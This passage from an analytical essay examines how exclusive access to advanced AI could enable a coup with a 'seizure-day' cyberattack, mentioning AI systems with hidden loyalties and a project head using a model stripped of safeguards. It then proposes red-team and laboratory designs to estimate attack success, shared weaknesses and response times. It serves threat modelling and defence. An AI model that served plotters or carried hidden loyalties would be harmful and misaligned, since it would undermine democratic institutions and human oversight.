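- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

If the first of these happened, Singh's coordination problem would largely disappear, because the ten commanders would have no troops and the plotters would not need to persuade them. A seizure-day attack would matter less, since its purpose is to stop people from responding while the plotters win support. It could even hurt the plotters if their AI systems depended on the power and data networks under attack.

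Exclusive access is more relevant to the attack itself. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. The head of an AI project could use a model without its safeguards, as AISI did in its tests, perhaps months before anyone else had a model as capable. A small group without a state's hackers would then have a similar ability to break into networks. A head of state already commands many of the institutions that a seizure-day attack would disable.

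The argument is a forecast about systems more capable than those of 2025, so it can't be based on cases of AI-enabled coups. The Zero Energy result supports one of its premises, that AI can make expert cyber skill available to very few people. It doesn't support the other premises about loyal armies or hidden loyalties, which no national exercise has tested.

### Exercises that would yield estimates

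Organisers could produce much better inputs for these calculations by designing some exercises as measurements. They could start by asking the organisation's security chief, the red team and a few outside forecasters to each write down, before a red-team test, the probability that defenders will notice the intrusion within a week.

The organisers could then score each prediction by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, with 1 for noticed and 0 for not noticed. Lower scores are better. Someone who predicted 80 percent would score 0.04 if the defenders noticed and 0.64 if they did not. After fifty tests, the organisers would know whose judgement to trust on similar questions. The opinions of the people who scored best would deserve more weight than those of an untested expert about an attack that nobody can safely test, such as one on a national payment system.

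A second design would compare attackers with different resources. Staff could defend identical test networks against teams of five with a freely downloadable AI model, teams of five with the most advanced model, and teams of fifty specialists. If the small teams did nearly as well as the large ones, that would be strong evidence against the assumption that only a state could attempt such an attack. The organisers would need several teams of each type, because one exceptional hacker could otherwise decide the result.

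To estimate a 70 percent attack success rate to within about 10 percentage points, organisers would have to test roughly 80 randomly chosen organisations. Even then, the chance that attacks on eight independent targets would all succeed could be anywhere from 2 percent (if the true rate were 60 percent) to 17 percent (if it were 80 percent), because an error in the rate for one target compounds across all eight.

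Red-team tests would also be an inefficient way to find out how often institutions fail together. Suppose that different teams test 100 pairs of organisations, and each organisation has a 70 percent chance of failing. If the outcomes are independent, both members should fail in about 49 pairs. If each pair has a 30 percent chance of a shared weakness that makes both fail, and each organisation's overall risk is still 70 percent, both should fail in about 53. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of four pairs, yet a weakness shared by eight organisations would raise the probability that all eight fail from 6 percent to 31 percent.

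Looking for shared components directly would be better. A regulator could ask institutions in several sectors for confidential lists of the suppliers and software that their essential services need, then count the overlaps. Volunteer institutions could then disconnect a non-critical service from a supplier that many of them use for four hours and record what stopped, how long their alternatives lasted and whether staff could work by hand. This would estimate how likely services are to fail if a shared supplier fails, but not how likely an attacker is to disable that supplier, which a red team could study separately.

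Kathy Hsu's proposals in FedScoop would give usable numbers for the response. She wants organisers to record how long decisions took, whether containment stopped the attacker and how it affected the service. She also wants them to state which systems they left out and to repeat the relevant test after each correction. Organisers can check their results against the target in the FBI's new strategy, which aims to cut the time between detecting a threat and warning partners from days to hours, and from hours to minutes.

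The effect of an outage on a coup is the hardest thing to measure, but researchers could at least test in a laboratory whether it helps or hurts the plotters. They could recruit several hundred people to play garrison commanders in groups of ten, and pay each player for ending on the winning side. In each group, either the government, the plotters, both or neither could send messages to everyone. If coups failed more often when neither side could broadcast than when both could, that would support the view that a general outage hurts plotters. Because the usual volunteers for such experiments are students, soldiers and officials should play some of the games too.
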